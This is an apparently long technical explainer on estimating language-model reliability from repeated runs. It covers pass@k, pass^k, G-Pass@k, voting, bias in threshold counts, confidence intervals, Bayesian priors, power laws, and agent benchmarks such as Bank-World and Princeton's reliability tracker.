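Model A scores 96% on pass@2 and 64% on pass^2, Model B scores 80% on both, and Model C scores about 93% and 67%. Each model's two scores add up to 160%. When models have equal averages, a higher pass^2 means a pass@2 that is lower by the same amount. Pass^2 equals μ² + v, where μ is the mean of the success probabilities across prompts and v is their variance. Two runs per prompt are therefore enough to estimate this spread, which a single run per prompt can't detect.

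Faghih and colleagues looked for such reversals among 118 pairs of real models whose averages were within two points of each other. They gave each model five attempts at each request, worded differently each time. In 53% of the pairs, one model was more likely to succeed at least once and the other was more likely to succeed all five times. Most of these reversals were small. The models differed by more than two points on both measures in only 11 pairs, and in 10 of those the curves crossed exactly once. The largest reversal was between LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Their averages were within 0.1 points, but the older model was 10.0 points ahead when all five attempts had to succeed and 9.3 points behind when one success was enough.

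### G-Pass@k as a smoothed threshold

The G-Pass@k score of Liu and colleagues has both a number of runs and a threshold. Let m be τk, rounded up to a whole number. For a prompt with success probability p, the score is the chance that at least m of k runs succeed:

Σ (k choose j) p^j (1 − p)^(k−j), summed over j from m to k.

The benchmark score is again the average over prompts. If m = 1, this is pass@k, and if m = k, it is pass^k. To estimate it from c successes in n runs, Liu and colleagues take the fraction of all groups of k runs that contain at least m successes:

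Σ (c choose j)(n − c choose k − j) / (n choose k), summed over the same j.

They present this as an approximation that improves as n grows. It is also unbiased for any n of at least k. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) shows that averaging over all groups of k independent runs is unbiased for any fixed scoring rule that ignores the order of the runs. The estimate is still noisy when n is small, and Liu and colleagues recommend at least 3k runs.

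G-Pass@k replaces the reliable share's sharp step at τ with a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve steepens around τ as k grows, so the score approaches R(τ), except that a prompt with p exactly equal to τ counts in full toward the reliable share but only about half toward G-Pass@k when k is large.

| Model | G-Pass@10 | G-Pass@16 | G-Pass@100 | R(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.6% | 14.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
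| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| C | 56.2% | 48.7% | 59.3% | 60% |

All the G-Pass scores in the table use a threshold of 0.9. Model C's score drops from k = 10 to k = 16 because the required number of successes is rounded up. At k = 10 the requirement is nine successes, which is exactly 90%, but at k = 16 it is 15, which is 93.75%. With fewer than ten runs, rounding up means every run must succeed, so G-Pass@k at 0.9 is the same as pass^k.

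G-Pass@k is also a weighted average of the reliability curve. Its weight at a threshold t is m(k choose m) t^(m−1) (1 − t)^(k−m), which peaks once, at (m − 1)/(k − 1), when m is between 1 and k. With k = 100 and m = 90, 89% of the weight falls between 0.85 and 0.95. An evaluator can therefore concentrate the weight around a chosen threshold by adding runs, which is impossible with pass^k.

### Majority voting and a threshold of one half

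Some systems run a model several times and return the answer that most runs agree on. Dragoi and colleagues equate the reliable share at 0.5 with maj@k, which counts a problem as solved if more than half of k runs are correct, but the two are equal only in the limit of many runs. For an odd k, maj@k is the same as G-Pass@k at a threshold of 0.5, so a prompt's chance of counting as solved rises smoothly with p instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at p = 0.5. With five runs, a majority is correct 68% of the time for a prompt with p = 0.6, which counts fully towards R(0.5), and 32% of the time for a prompt with p = 0.4, which doesn't count.

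Adding votes pushes these chances towards 100% and 0%, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. For p above 0.5 and k independent votes, *Odds Law* (2026) gives an upper limit of exp(−2k(p − 0.5)²) on the chance that the correct answer lacks a majority. For p = 0.6, the limit is about 13% with 101 votes and less than 0.01% with 501. A prompt with p = 0.51 needs 100 times as many votes for the same limit.

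Voting can also change a system's reliable share, because the voted answer has its own success probability. With five votes, Model A's chance of a correct majority is 94% on every prompt, so its reliable share at a threshold of 0.9 rises from 0% to 100%. Model B stays at 80%, since voting can't help on prompts it never solves. Model C stays at 60%, because the success probability on its weaker prompts rises only from 57.5% to 64%. If you can run each request five times, Model A becomes the best choice at this threshold.

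In practice, voting systems usually return the most common answer even if it has less than half the votes, a method called self-consistency. This method has no fixed threshold, as Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge, because the result depends on whether the wrong answers agree. Gui and colleagues give the example of a system that draws nine responses at random from 20 stored ones, of which eight are correct (a 40% success rate). The vote is correct 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses are identical and 97.8% of the time if they are all different.

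With two possible answers, all wrong votes go to the same alternative, so p alone determines the outcome. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that with more answers, the long-run result depends on whether the correct answer is the most common one. A correct answer with a probability of 0.3 will eventually win if every wrong answer is less likely. Every prompt with p above 0.5 meets this condition, so in the long run self-consistency solves at least as many prompts as a strict majority vote.

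More votes can also make a wrong answer more certain. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports results from nine attempts at each problem in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. For both GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correct answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of problems. Pass@9 would count those problems as solved. Bay and Yearick argue that pass@k overstates what most deployed systems can deliver because few tasks have a dependable way to recognise the correct attempt.

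### "At least k" scoring in evaluation software

Inspect is evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its documentation, *Scoring Metrics*, lists an option called `at_least_{k}`, which gives a prompt 1 if at least k runs are correct and 0 otherwise. With ten runs and `at_least_9`, the average of these scores is the share of prompts with nine or more successes, which estimates G-Pass@10 at 0.9. Inspect also has options for pass@k and pass^k. The documentation includes sample code for a custom measure of the share of prompts that score at or above a threshold. If each prompt's score is its average over repeated runs, this measure gives the share of prompts whose observed pass rate reaches the threshold.

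Two details of Inspect could mislead an evaluator. In `at_least_{k}`, k is the required number of successes, and the number of runs is set separately. Raising the runs from 10 to 20 without changing `at_least_9` lowers the required success rate from 90% to 45%. Inspect's `mode` option returns the most common score, not the most common answer. If eight of 20 runs are correct, it marks the prompt as a failure even when the correct answer would have won a vote.

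Some evaluation software lacks this option. The lm-evaluation-harness document *scoring and metrics* lists only the first result, the average and pass@k for repeated runs, so an evaluator who wants to require a minimum number of successes would have to add that calculation.

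## Estimating the reliable share from a limited number of runs

The reliable share depends on each prompt's success probability p, but an evaluator sees only counts, such as nine successes in ten runs. The obvious estimate is the share of prompts whose observed pass rate c/n reaches the threshold. Dragoi and colleagues estimate their curves this way, and the custom measure in Inspect's documentation uses the same method. Substituting c/n for p works well for average accuracy, but it can give a badly wrong reliable share.

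### Why counting gives the wrong share

Suppose an evaluator estimates the reliable share at a threshold of 0.9 by running each of the three invented models ten times on every prompt and counting the prompts with at least nine successes. The average estimate for Model A is 38%, although its true share is 0%. The average estimate is 80% for Model B, which is correct, and 56% for Model C, whose true share is 60%.

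Each of Model A's prompts has p = 0.8, but about 38% of them get nine or ten successes by luck and are wrongly counted as reliable. No unlucky prompts offset them, because a prompt with p = 0.8 shouldn't be counted at all. An average doesn't have this problem, since a prompt with ten successes raises it by as much as a prompt with six lowers it. Model C has errors in both directions. About 9% of its strong prompts miss the threshold by bad luck, which lowers the estimated share by 5.2 points, and about 3% of its weak prompts reach it by good luck, which raises the share by 1.3 points.

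These expected counts are the G-Pass@10 scores from the previous section, so the count is an unbiased estimate of G-Pass@10. It is a biased estimate of R(0.9), but the bias shrinks as the number of runs grows.

| Runs per prompt | Successes needed | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 5 | 33% | 80% | 49% |
| 10 | 9 | 38% | 80% | 56% |
| 20 | 18 | 21% | 80% | 56% |
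| 50 | 45 | 5% | 80% | 58% |
| 100 | 90 | 0.6% | 80% | 59% |
| True R(0.9) | | 0% | 80% | 60% |

With one run per prompt, c/n is either 0 or 1, so the counted share equals the average accuracy at every threshold. Adding runs doesn't improve the estimate steadily, because the number of successes must be a whole number. At a 90% threshold, a prompt with 19 runs needs 18 successes, or 94.7%, and Model A's expected share is 8%. With 20 runs, a prompt still needs 18 successes, but that is now exactly 90%, and the expected share rises to 21%.

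No way of scoring each prompt from c removes the bias completely, because the expected value of any such score is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, and no polynomial is 0 at every p below 0.9 and 1 at every p above it. Pass@k and pass^k do have unbiased estimates when k is at most n, because they are polynomials in p of degree k.

Adding prompts reduces the random variation in the counted share but not its bias. On a benchmark of 100 prompts, Model A's counted share would usually fall between 28% and 47%. On 10,000 similar prompts, it would usually be within a percentage point of 38%, which still differs from the true share.

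### Prompts near the threshold

Most errors come from prompts with success probabilities close to the threshold. At τ = 0.9, the chance of wrongly counting a prompt as reliable falls to 5% after about 50 runs if p = 0.8, about 150 if p = 0.85, and about 2,700 if p = 0.89. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Model B needs so few runs because none of its prompts has a success probability near 0.9.

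In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured this problem for prompts with low pass rates. Researchers who train models by reinforcement learning often label a prompt "difficult" if the model's pass rate on it is at most 10%. Chakma and colleagues evaluated one small Qwen model twice, unchanged, on the same 1,023 mathematics problems and compared the two lists of difficult prompts. The number of prompts on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, was 0.80 with 32 runs per prompt and 0.88 with 128. Most of the prompts that appeared on only one list had pass rates near 10%.

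To plan future evaluations, Chakma and colleagues estimated the distribution of success probabilities and used it to calculate the agreement to expect from any number of runs. They expected agreement of 0.63 with eight runs and 0.73 with 16. They also fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 runs before collecting the data, and both measurements fell within the predicted ranges. Reaching 0.90 would take about 242 runs per prompt, and 0.95 about 2,111, though both figures are extrapolations beyond the 128 runs they had. The number of runs needed could be quite different for another model or threshold, because it depends on how many prompts have success probabilities near the threshold.

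They also found that one large test is better than several small ones. Pooling all 128 runs gave an agreement of 0.88, but splitting them into four blocks of 32 and requiring a prompt to qualify in every block gave 0.79. Repeated pass-or-fail tests effectively change the threshold, because a prompt near it will probably fail at least one of them. An evaluator who runs a benchmark on several days should therefore add up the successes from all the days before applying the threshold.

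Two evaluations can find about the same share of prompts reliable but disagree on which ones, if roughly as many prompts leave the reliable list as join it. Agreement on the share may be enough for comparing models, but not for choosing which requests to hand over to one. A stable share can also be wrong, as Model A's 38% shows.

### What a high threshold costs

Sometimes an evaluator wants to be confident that one particular prompt meets the threshold. The usual standard is 95% confidence, meaning that a prompt at or below the threshold would pass the test at most 5% of the time. If every run succeeds, the number of runs n must satisfy

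τⁿ ≤ 0.05.

| Threshold | Successes in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |

A single failure raises the number of runs required from 299 to 473 at a threshold of 0.99, and from 29 to 46 at 0.9. Ten successes in ten runs show only that p is above about 0.74. The usual standard error formula doesn't help here because, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, it gives zero whenever all runs succeed or all fail, even though p may not be exactly 1 or 0.

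Testing 100 prompts at the 0.99 threshold would take 29,900 runs, or 299 per prompt, unless the evaluator uses sampling methods designed for rare failures. Even with that many runs, the share of prompts that pass would be a poor estimate of the reliable share. A prompt with p = 0.995 is above the threshold but has only a 22% chance of 299 successes in a row, and one with p = 0.999 has a 74% chance. The test therefore fails many prompts that are above the threshold. It also passes about 5% of those just below it, so a model with p slightly under 0.99 on all 100 prompts would still pass on about five.

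The same uncertainty applies to prompts that a model never solves in testing. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a set of problems chosen because a model had failed all 128 attempts at each. With 128 new attempts at each problem, the model would be expected to solve about 19.5% of the problems at least once. For example, a model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 128 times in a row more than half the time.

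### Why more prompts don't replace more runs

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that a fixed number of runs per prompt is generally not enough to recover the true reliable share, however many prompts are tested and even with a better analysis than counting. Their result concerns the moments of the success probabilities. The first moment is the average of p over all prompts, the second is the average of p², and the jth is the average of p^j, which is pass^j.

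The chance of c successes in n runs is

(n choose c) p^c (1 − p)^(n−c).

If a model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, its probability of getting k successes in n independent runs is a polynomial in p of degree n. The average of this probability over all prompts depends only on the first n moments of the distribution of p. If two models have the same first n moments, n runs per prompt will produce the same expected mix of results for both, regardless of how many prompts are added.

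Two runs per prompt can fail to distinguish models with very different reliable shares. Model D, a fourth invented model, has p = 0.875 on six-sevenths of a large pool of prompts and p = 0.35 on the remaining seventh. Its average is 80%, and its second moment equals Model C's. With two runs per prompt, both models succeed twice on about 67% of prompts, once on 25% and not at all on 7%. Yet at a threshold of 0.9, Model C's reliable share is 60% and Model D's is 0%. With three runs, Model C succeeds every time on 59.0% of prompts and Model D on 58.0%, a gap that would take thousands of prompts to detect.

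Model A is an exception, because two runs on each of many prompts would be enough to identify it. If the second moment equals the square of the average, every prompt must have the same p. Singh and Singh acknowledge such cases, but real models are unlikely to be so uniform.

They then measured the problem on published data in which Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem, treating the resulting pass rates as the true success probabilities. They wanted to estimate the average chance that 1,000 attempts at a problem all fail, which is 1 minus pass@1000. They calculated the full range of values for this average that would fit the results of 16 or 64 runs per problem, assuming an unlimited number of similar problems.

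| Benchmark and model | Actual value | Range from 16 runs | Range from 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), 70B | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests (programming), 70B | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 runs, the highest possible reliable share was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the benchmark and model. With 64 runs the ranges were narrow, but that narrowness depends on having unlimited problems. For a simulated MATH evaluation of the 8B model with 16 runs per problem, a simple method with a 95% guarantee typically gave a range from almost zero to 42%. That method uses only the share of problems with no successes, so one that used more of the results could give a somewhat narrower range.

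The chance of 1,000 straight failures depends on the lowest part of the reliability curve. The theorem also applies to the highest part, because swapping successes and failures turns one into the other. It applies to the reliable share at any threshold between 0 and 1 as well, because a step function isn't a polynomial.

The theorem covers what an evaluator can learn by adding prompts while the number of runs stays fixed. On a fixed benchmark, each prompt's results provide information about its p, and more runs bring its pass rate closer to p. The evaluator still has to determine how much uncertainty to report when the number of runs is limited.

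### Putting a range on the reliable share

Two counts are enough to put a rough range on the share. Choose one number of successes, a, somewhat below τn and another, b, somewhat above it. Let P_a and P_b be the chances that a prompt with p exactly equal to τ reaches a and b successes, and let T_a and T_b be the shares of prompts that do. Every prompt that meets the threshold has at least a P_a chance of reaching a, and every prompt that doesn't has at most a P_b chance of reaching b. Apart from luck in the counts, this gives

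(T_b − P_b) / (1 − P_b) ≤ R(τ) ≤ T_a / P_a.

For a threshold of 0.5 and 128 runs per prompt, we can use cutoffs of a = 54 and b = 74 successes. A prompt with success probability p = 0.5 has about a 97% chance of at least 54 successes and a 5% chance of at least 74. If 66% of prompts reach 54 successes and 60% reach 74, then the reliable share R(0.5) is between about 58% and 68%.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) develops a fuller, four-step version of this idea that uses about 30 cutoffs and accounts for chance.

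1. For each cutoff k, calculate the share of prompts with at least k successes.
2. Take any possible distribution of success probabilities across the benchmark. Calculate the shares it would be expected to produce, and how much luck in the runs would make them vary.
3. Keep the distribution if all the observed shares are close enough to the expected ones. Ye sets the margins so that the true distribution has at least a 95% chance of being kept.
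4. Find the lowest and highest reliable shares among the distributions that remain. These are the ends of the confidence interval.

There are infinitely many possible distributions, but a computer can search them by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into small cells and solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem.

The resulting interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true share on the fixed benchmark, for any number of prompts or runs and any success probabilities. The guarantee also covers all thresholds at once, so an evaluator can draw the whole reliability curve with its uncertainty, or choose a threshold after seeing the results, without weakening the guarantee.

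The margins depend on how much the counts would vary if the evaluator ran the same prompts again. For Model B, the counts wouldn't vary, since 80 prompts always succeed and 20 always fail. Methods that treat the prompts as a fresh random sample give wider margins because they include variation from drawing new prompts, which doesn't occur when the same benchmark is repeated.

Ye applied the method to two small reasoning models, the second made by training the first further with reinforcement learning. Each model had attempted each of 1,060 mathematics problems 128 times. The interval for R(0.5) was 56.9% to 65.3% for the original model and 67.0% to 72.4% for the further-trained one. These intervals are fairly narrow because few problems were close to the threshold. Only 5.9% of problems for the original model and 3.7% for the further-trained one had between 54 and 74 successes.

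The share of problems with any chance of success was much harder to measure. It was at least 89.1% for the original model and 87.1% for the trained one, the shares that each had solved at least once. The upper limit was 100% for both, because no number of failures proves that p is 0. A problem with a success probability of one in 10,000 would produce 128 straight failures about 99% of the time. In the formula above, P_a can be as close to zero as you like, so the upper limit is useless. At a threshold of 1, one failure proves that a model is not perfect on a prompt, so the data give an upper limit for R(1) but no useful lower one. Thresholds such as 0.99 have nearly the same problem unless there are several hundred runs.

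Many evaluators would instead use a bootstrap. They treat the observed pass rates as the true probabilities, draw many random samples of prompts from the benchmark with replacement, and report the range of the resulting shares. In Ye's simulations, these ranges failed to reach 95% coverage in 41 of 135 combinations of distribution, benchmark size, number of runs and target. The targets were smoothed versions of the share with p above 0, which give partial credit to prompts with very small success probabilities. Most of the failures occurred with 32 runs per prompt.

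The bootstrap fails because resampling the prompts doesn't correct the bias in the count. For Model A with ten runs, it would typically give a range of about 28% to 47% when the true value is 0%. In tests based on real models' results, its intervals for the smoothed share were only about five percentage points wide, but with 32 runs per prompt they never contained the true value for at least one combination of model and benchmark. The bootstrap's error is smaller when few prompts are near the threshold. For R(0.5) in the two reasoning models, it gave intervals similar to Ye's.

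Ye's guarantee requires wider intervals. On the combined data from eight model-benchmark pairs, the interval for one smoothed share was 28 points wide with 32 runs, 14 points with 128 and 6 points with 512. With only 30 prompts, the simulated intervals were 32 to 39 points wide. The method is also more conservative than necessary, since the true distribution fell outside its margins at most 0.2% of the time instead of the permitted 5%. An approximate method called AMARI gave narrower intervals on the real data with up to 128 runs, but it handles one target at a time and has no exact guarantee.

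### A fixed benchmark or a wider population of tasks

Ye's intervals apply only to the prompts in the benchmark. That is enough to compare two models on a published test, or to check a model on the 100 requests your company sends every day. The intervals are too narrow for estimating reliability across a wider population of tasks, because they leave out the uncertainty about untested prompts.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. A common shortcut treats each model's 495 results as independent. The resulting interval for average accuracy was typically about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for performance on those 99 problems.

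For Model B, the same interval is too wide for the fixed benchmark and too narrow for a wider population of prompts. With 100 prompts and ten runs on each, the shortcut gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The correct figure for the fixed benchmark is zero, because Model B would get exactly the same score every time. For the wider population it is 4 points, because the runs provide only 100 independent observations, one per prompt.

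For a population, extra runs reduce the luck within the runs but not v, the variance of the success probabilities between prompts. With r runs on each of n prompts, the variance of the average score is

(v + w/r) / n,

where w is the average of p(1 − p). Even unlimited runs leave v/n. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, they would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the typical model and 23% at most. If the aim is to estimate average accuracy as precisely as possible, they calculate that repeating runs starts to pay off only when obtaining a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per prompt and spending most of the remaining budget on new problems.

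Using only a few runs per prompt is a poor way to estimate a reliable share at 0.9. With three runs, a prompt counts as reliable only if all three succeed, and Model A would get a share of 51%. Estimating the average takes many prompts, while estimating the reliable share also takes many runs per prompt, so an evaluator with a fixed number of runs who wants both must compromise. With 1,000 runs, for example, running 100 prompts ten times each gives a badly biased count for Model A. Running ten prompts 100 times each reduces the bias to less than a percentage point, but ten prompts provide very little information about a wider population of prompts.

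Even knowing every p exactly wouldn't remove the uncertainty from sampling prompts. If 60 out of 100 randomly chosen prompts are reliable, the 95% margin for the population is about 10 percentage points either way. In Ye's simulations with 1,000 prompts and 128 runs, the typical interval for a smoothed share widened from 6 points to about 15 when the target changed from the fixed benchmark to the population. AMARI's typical interval was 6.5 points wide, and Ye recommends it for population estimates of a single quantity chosen in advance.

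### Bayesian estimates and what they assume

A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, which states how likely each value of p is before any runs, and updates it with the results to give a posterior. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, use a uniform prior, which treats every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n runs, the posterior for that prompt is a Beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and n − c + 1. Its mean is

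(c + 1) / (n + 2).

Nine successes in ten runs give an estimate of 83%, and ten in ten give 92%, so the estimate stays below 100% even after a perfect record. Hariri and colleagues average these estimates over all the prompts to estimate the model's average accuracy, and they derive an exact formula for its uncertainty. With a uniform prior, this method always ranks models in the same order as the ordinary average, because it moves every model's score towards 50% by the same rule.

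Averaging the posterior probability that p is at least τ across all prompts gives an estimate of the reliable share. Each prompt counts as its probability rather than as 0 or 1. At a threshold of 0.9, a prompt with ten successes in ten runs counts as 0.69, one with nine as 0.30, and one with eight as 0.09.

| Model | Counting, 10 runs | Uniform prior, 10 runs | True R(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 19% | 0% |
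| B | 80% | 55% | 80% |
| C | 56% | 32% | 60% |

The estimate for Model A improves, but those for B and C get much worse. A uniform prior puts only 10% of prompts at a success probability of 0.9 or higher, and ten runs aren't enough to outweigh it. This prior is harmless for ranking models by average accuracy, but it strongly affects the reliable share at a high threshold. With 100 runs, Model B's estimate returns to 80%.

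A better prior would match how success probabilities actually vary, which an evaluator can estimate from the results for all the prompts together. A common choice is a Beta distribution, a smooth curve whose shape depends on two numbers. Singh and Singh tested it on the 10,000-run data by fitting the curve to the expected results of 64 runs per problem. For GSM8K, the fitted curve understated the chance of 1,000 straight failures by a factor of at least 85. For the other three combinations of model and benchmark, its forecasts were 4.5% to 29% above the upper end of the plausible range.

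Chakma and colleagues used a method, published by Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1956, that finds the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely, without assuming its shape. It predicted well how much repeated evaluations would agree. But Ye points out that the result is only one of many distributions that fit the counts, so the limit that Singh and Singh proved still applies.

Results from an earlier version of a model can also serve as a prior. Hariri and colleagues simulated eight models and slightly changed versions of them, then used up to 16 earlier runs per question to help rank the new versions. With few new runs, adding a few old ones improved the rankings. Using 16 old runs helped at first but later made the rankings worse, because the old results outweighed the new ones. If an update lowered p from 0.95 to 0.85 on a group of important prompts, a strong prior would also hide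 the drop that someone measuring the reliable share needs to find.

Like the other methods in this section, these estimates assume that runs of the same prompt are independent and that p stays constant. Zhou and colleagues warn that a provider's caching, or changes to its service during the test, could break these assumptions. If a provider returned one stored reply ten times, the evaluator would learn no more than from a single run.

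## How success and failure are spread over real prompts

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a prompt's success probability. The Llama 3 data that Brown and colleagues released in 2024 include 10,000 runs per problem, which allows a much closer estimate. Singh and Singh report that the 70-billion-parameter model never solved 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems. On the 127 GSM8K problems, its success probability was about 0.0013 on one problem and above 0.2 on each of the other 126.

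After 10,000 failures in a row, a problem's success probability is almost certainly below 0.001. At any threshold above that, the model's reliable share on CodeContests is therefore at most 53 out of 140, or 38%. On GSM8K, R(0.2) is 99%, but R(0.9) could be much lower, because R(0.2) also counts problems with p = 0.3. Llama 3 is far behind current models, but the data show how differently one model's success probabilities can be spread on two benchmarks. Milletarì and Kundu note more generally that changing the mix of tasks or the agent can change the distribution.

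The spread determines how much the choice of threshold matters. For a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher one τ₂,

R(τ₁) − R(τ₂) = share of prompts with τ₁ ≤ p < τ₂.

Raising the success threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the reliable share by the fraction of prompts whose success probabilities lie between those values. The drop is small if almost every probability is near 0 or 1, but it is 50 percentage points if half the prompts fall in that range.

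### Near-zero probabilities and power laws

Problems that a model solves once in a thousand attempts add nothing to the reliable share at 0.9, but they have a large effect on pass@k. Brown and colleagues found that as the number of attempts k grows, pass@k approaches 100% along a power law:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a k^(−b),

where a and b depend on the model and benchmark. When pass@k is close to 1, the left-hand side is almost equal to the share of problems still unsolved. With b = 1, ten times as many attempts would leave about a tenth as many problems unsolved.

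Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this is slower than you would expect from any single problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. At p = 0.1, that chance is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after 100.

The average falls more slowly because the easier problems soon stop contributing to it. After 100 attempts, most of the remaining failures come from problems with success probabilities around 0.01 or lower, and after 1,000 attempts they come from still harder ones. If success probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average chance of k failures would be

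∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1),

which is 9% after ten attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. Each problem follows an exponential curve, yet the average follows a power law with b = 1.

More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent b appears if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of success probabilities near 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). When b is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches 0, so very hard problems are especially common.

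They checked this on Pythia, a family of small open models, with 128 mathematics problems, and on several larger models with 159 harmful requests, counting a harmful reply as a success. The curves for individual problems and requests were exponential, and the averages followed power laws for every model except Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B gave at least one harmful reply to every request within the attempts allowed, so it had no cluster of requests with near-zero success probabilities, and its average curve fell faster than a power law.

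A power law can fit well even when the reliable share is zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the highest success probability in most of these datasets was only about 0.01 or 0.1. A model with a success probability of 0.01 on every problem would solve almost all of them at least once given 1,000 attempts at each, but none would count as reliable at a threshold of 0.02.

The same mathematics applies if you swap successes and failures. If failure probabilities cluster near zero in the same way, pass^k falls as a power law. A slow decline in pass^k can therefore come from many prompts with success probabilities just below 1, even if none reaches 1.

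### Current agents have many results in the middle

Published data on current models have far fewer runs per task, usually five to ten. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on simulated banking work, such as reconciling records and making approved payments. Each model attempted each task eight times, and an attempt passed only if it met every requirement. These are the results for the 25 tasks in which the agent also had to deal with a simulated colleague.

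| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks never passed | Passed 1–7 times | Passed all 8 times | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 7 | 16 | 2 | 15.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 11 | 9 | 5 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 6 | 18 | 1 | 10.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 3 | 22 | 0 | 3.1% |

Gemini and Grok have the same average, but Grok's successes are spread over more tasks. Grok passed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once but none in all eight attempts. Sol's average is slightly lower than Opus's, but Sol passed more than twice as many tasks in all eight attempts.

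The variance of the success probabilities is pass^2 minus the square of the average, and this measure of spread isn't inflated by luck in the eight attempts. The standard deviation is about 0.16 for Grok, 0.26 for Gemini, 0.32 for Opus and 0.43 for Sol. The largest possible value for a model with Sol's average is 0.49, which it would reach only if every task had a success probability of 0 or 1. Sol is therefore the closest of the four to the invented Model B, so the threshold should matter least for it.

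There were only 25 tasks, so these differences could easily change on another set. Rupawalla found the differences in average pass rate inconclusive. Eight attempts are also too few to identify reliable tasks with much confidence, because a task with p = 0.9 has only a 43% chance of passing all eight.

The failures in *Bank-World* also suggest why some success probabilities are so close to 0 or 1. In one task, an agent had to divide $40,000 among business partners. Gemini got the division wrong in all eight attempts and Grok in seven. All 15 wrong answers had the same payments, apparently because the agents left out a $275 item. Opus and Sol divided the money correctly every time. Rerunning a model will rarely help when it makes the same mistake in almost every run.

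*AOI* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing faults in cloud computing. The system attempted each of 86 tasks five times and had mixed results on half of them. It solved 14 tasks every time, 16 three or four times, 27 once or twice, and 29 never. It therefore meets a threshold of one success in five attempts on 66% of tasks, a threshold of three on 35%, and a threshold of five on 16%.

*AOI* treats the 29 unsolved tasks as hard limits on the system's abilities, but five attempts are too few to show that. A task with a 10% success probability goes unsolved in five attempts 59% of the time. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) is more careful about concluding that an agent can never solve a task. Its small coding agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. A modified version then attempted each of those 83 tasks eight more times and solved seven of them at least once,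 with ten successes in 664 runs. The paper does not attribute these successes to the modification, because the unmodified agent could have produced that few by chance. The other 76 tasks remained unsolved after 16 runs, so the success probability was probably close to zero for most of the 83.

### Princeton's study of agent reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison of consistency across model generations. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks: GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. The 165 GAIA tasks involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. The airline part was reduced to 26 tasks after another team found errors in the other 24.

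Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. They calculated 12 scores from the results, covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

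The score most relevant here is outcome consistency. For a task with observed pass rate p̂, it is

(2p̂ − 1)²,

averaged over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With their true success probabilities, the three invented models with 80% averages would score 0.36 for A, 1 for B and about 0.50 for C.

Outcome consistency measures spread, so it can't replace the reliable share. An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, an agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80, close to the 0.85 of an agent with 80.0% accuracy. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50.3% accuracy. This is partly due to arithmetic, because an agent with average accuracy μ can't score below (2μ − 1)², which is close to zero only when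 μ is close to one half. An improving agent could therefore become less consistent as it starts to solve tasks it used to fail every time.

Five runs also make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. A task with p = 0.5 should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and are sometimes lopsided by chance. Princeton University says the score describes the observed runs and isn't an estimate for a larger set. Correcting for this bias would change the tracker's range from 0.55–0.87 to roughly 0.44–0.84.

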